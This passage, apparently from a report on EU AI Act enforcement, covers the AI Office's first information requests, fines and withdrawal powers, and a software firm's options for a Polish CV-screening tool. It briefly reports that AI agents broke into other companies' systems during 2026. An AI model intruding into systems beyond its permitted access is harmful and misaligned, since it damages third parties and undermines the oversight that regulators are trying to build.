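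An evaluation could go further. The AI Office can use one to check compliance with Article 53 as well as to investigate systemic risks. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*, independent experts can carry out evaluations on the Office's behalf. In principle, they could test how well a model reads Polish. However, the Office appears to be preparing mainly for systemic-risk evaluations. For example, the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert input on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

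The Commission's power under Article 93 to require compliance with Article 53 is the most useful one for a downstream company, because the Commission could use it to make the AI company complete its documentation. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, but this would do the software company more harm than good if its product depends on that model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned withdrawal in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, but only for "extreme cases", and missing information about Polish documents is very unlikely to be one.

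Under Article 101, a provider with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so refusing to answer one customer would probably lead to a far smaller fine, if any. The Act does not give the software company a share of the fine or an express claim to damages.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests to mean that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared the necessary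 documentation, either signed the Code or found another way to comply, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointed the representative the Act requires.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to the AFP report *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Borak (2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

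Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail, based on an interview with Virkkunen. The Commission asked certain developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

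None of these accounts mentions the information that providers owe to downstream companies. The closest is Mätzler's remark that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation, which should include the Annex XII items. The accounts only outline the Office's questions, so it may have asked about those items too. But there is no public evidence that it has examined whether customers receive this information or whether it is useful.

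The requests are a step before a possible investigation. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv. The known follow-up has also concerned safety. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices.

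This focus is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The AI Office also has limited staff, with more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter concerns the most advanced models, but documentation for downstream companies also relies on providers' own statements, so customers have to find the errors themselves until the AI Office checks it.

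### Building the tool without the information

The software company must still meet its own legal obligations if the provider does not respond. From December 2027, it may not sell a new screening tool until it has completed the conformity assessment under Article 43, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements.

The software company's decision to go ahead therefore depends on which information is missing. It can go ahead without knowing how much energy was used to train the model. It can measure accuracy on Polish CVs itself or pay an independent laboratory to do it. But no test today can show how the model will behave after next month's update. If the AI company refuses to promise a fixed version, the software company can run the same 50 CVs through the tool every day. This would usually reveal a sudden drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy, but could easily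 miss a drop of three points, which is only one or two CVs.

A model with downloadable weights solves this problem because the software company can keep using the same copy, but it does not necessarily solve the others. The Open Source Initiative (2025), which campaigns for a strict definition of open source, warned that some companies market models as open while withholding parts of the code and information about the training data. It argued that this makes it extremely difficult for small companies in particular to assess risks such as bias. The software company should therefore compare what each developer has published and check whether the more open model is accurate enough and affordable to run.

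The company can also limit what the tool does. It could use the model to extract dates, show each date next to the original text, and leave the scoring to recruiters. It could exclude Polish CVs from automated screening until it has tested the tool on them, provided that Polish-speaking applicants do not wait longer or receive less attention.

A company should not deploy the tool if errors could cause serious harm and the company can neither measure how often they happen nor rely on staff to catch them. A hospital in that position should not let a model draft dosage instructions, however much time it would save. An employer has an easier decision, because its recruiters can keep reading applications themselves while the software company looks for an answer. Before buying the tool, the employer can ask to see the software company's questions to the AI company and the replies. If neither company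 has tested Polish CVs, the employer should not use the tool for jobs that attract Polish-speaking applicants.
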